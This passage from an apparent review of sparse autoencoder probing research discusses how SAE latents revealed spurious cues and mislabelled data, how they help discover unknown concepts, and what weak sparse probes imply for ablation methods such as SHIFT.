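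This is good evidence that SAE latents can help under a realistic shift, although Goodfire is an interpretability company reporting on its own product. It is weaker evidence that SAEs isolate concepts, because the classifier was a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that could use all 32,768 latents instead of a chosen few.

### Finding faulty labels and spurious cues

Even when SAE probes classify less accurately, their latents may reveal what a classifier relies on. For example, in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

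An ordinary probe revealed the same cue. When the researchers applied their logistic regression to 2.8 million tokens of general text, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation.

Another latent revealed faulty labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The latent responded to sentences such as "He will can go", which CoLA labels as grammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also identified mislabelled sentences, including some of the same ones.

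On the sentences with disputed labels, the single latent agreed with the language models more often than logistic regression did. But the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse where the labels were right. It may simply have fitted CoLA's labels less closely, whether right or wrong.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say these problems were considerably easier to find with SAEs because tools such as Neuronpedia already exist. They also expect, but didn't test, that their method for ordinary probes would miss a cue that was only the second or third most important feature.

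Smith and colleagues similarly found that a latent for question marks separated their harmful and harmless prompts well, and then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions. They doubt they would have found this with linear probes alone, although they accept that the method of Kantamneni and colleagues might have worked. They corrected the formatting before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score.

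These cases show that latents can reveal cues that nobody planted. The evidence from SHIFT left this open, because the researchers knew from the start that gender was the cue. After finding these cues, the researchers in the harmful-intent study repaired the data instead of ablating the latents.

### Discovering unknown concepts

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are good for discovering unknown concepts, which is the task in the tests they win. In the tests they lose, a method must detect or produce a concept named in advance. SAEs are at a disadvantage there because their latents contain less information than the original activations.

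Their best evidence comes from a study led by Movva, which used an SAE to generate hypotheses about which properties of news headlines predict how many readers click on them. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. Another study used a related method to examine how a language model writes rhyming couplets. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ends with that word, which suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and further experiments confirmed this.

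Peng and colleagues also explain why an imprecise latent does less harm in discovery. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for it directly and check whether the concept predicts the outcome, so it matters little if the latent misses some examples. In ablation, however, any part of the cue that the latents miss stays in the model.

The distinction fits most but not all of the results. Goodfire's probes did well with concepts that people had specified in advance. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can also beat simple baselines at making a model write about a given concept, though this is a different task from detecting one. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, SAEs revealed nothing that ordinary probes couldn't.

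### What weak probes imply for ablation

Marks objected that sparse probing isn't a good test of whether latents represent concepts cleanly. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise much better than ordinary ones. A comment on the post by Kantamneni and Engels gives some reasons. The model may not represent the task's concept at the chosen layer, or the concept may consist of many smaller ones. An ordinary probe can still combine many weak signals, which a sparse probe can't do.

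Neel Nanda, who worked on both negative studies, replied that a small gap wouldn't have worried him. He took the large gap on harmful intent to mean that the SAE had failed to find the right concept, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAE is poor.

Marks considers it a fair test to have people choose which latents to keep or remove, as in SHIFT. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar test in which o1 pruned the latents instead of a person, and the gains were small. But their probe could use only the latents it was given, at most eight. SHIFT removes the chosen latents and keeps everything else, including the error term. The intended signal can therefore remain after ablation even if no latent represents it well, so a weak SAE probe doesn't show that ablation fails.

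The results weaken the assumption that a person can predict from a latent's description how it will behave on new data. Anyone following SHIFT would have kept the living-room latent and removed the laboratory one, but neither choice would have fixed the probe in French.

Gender in the biographies was a favourable case for ablation, whereas harmful intent took about 20 latents just to fit the training data. To ablate a cue that complex, a person would have to identify every latent that carries it and judge whether each one also carries the intended signal.
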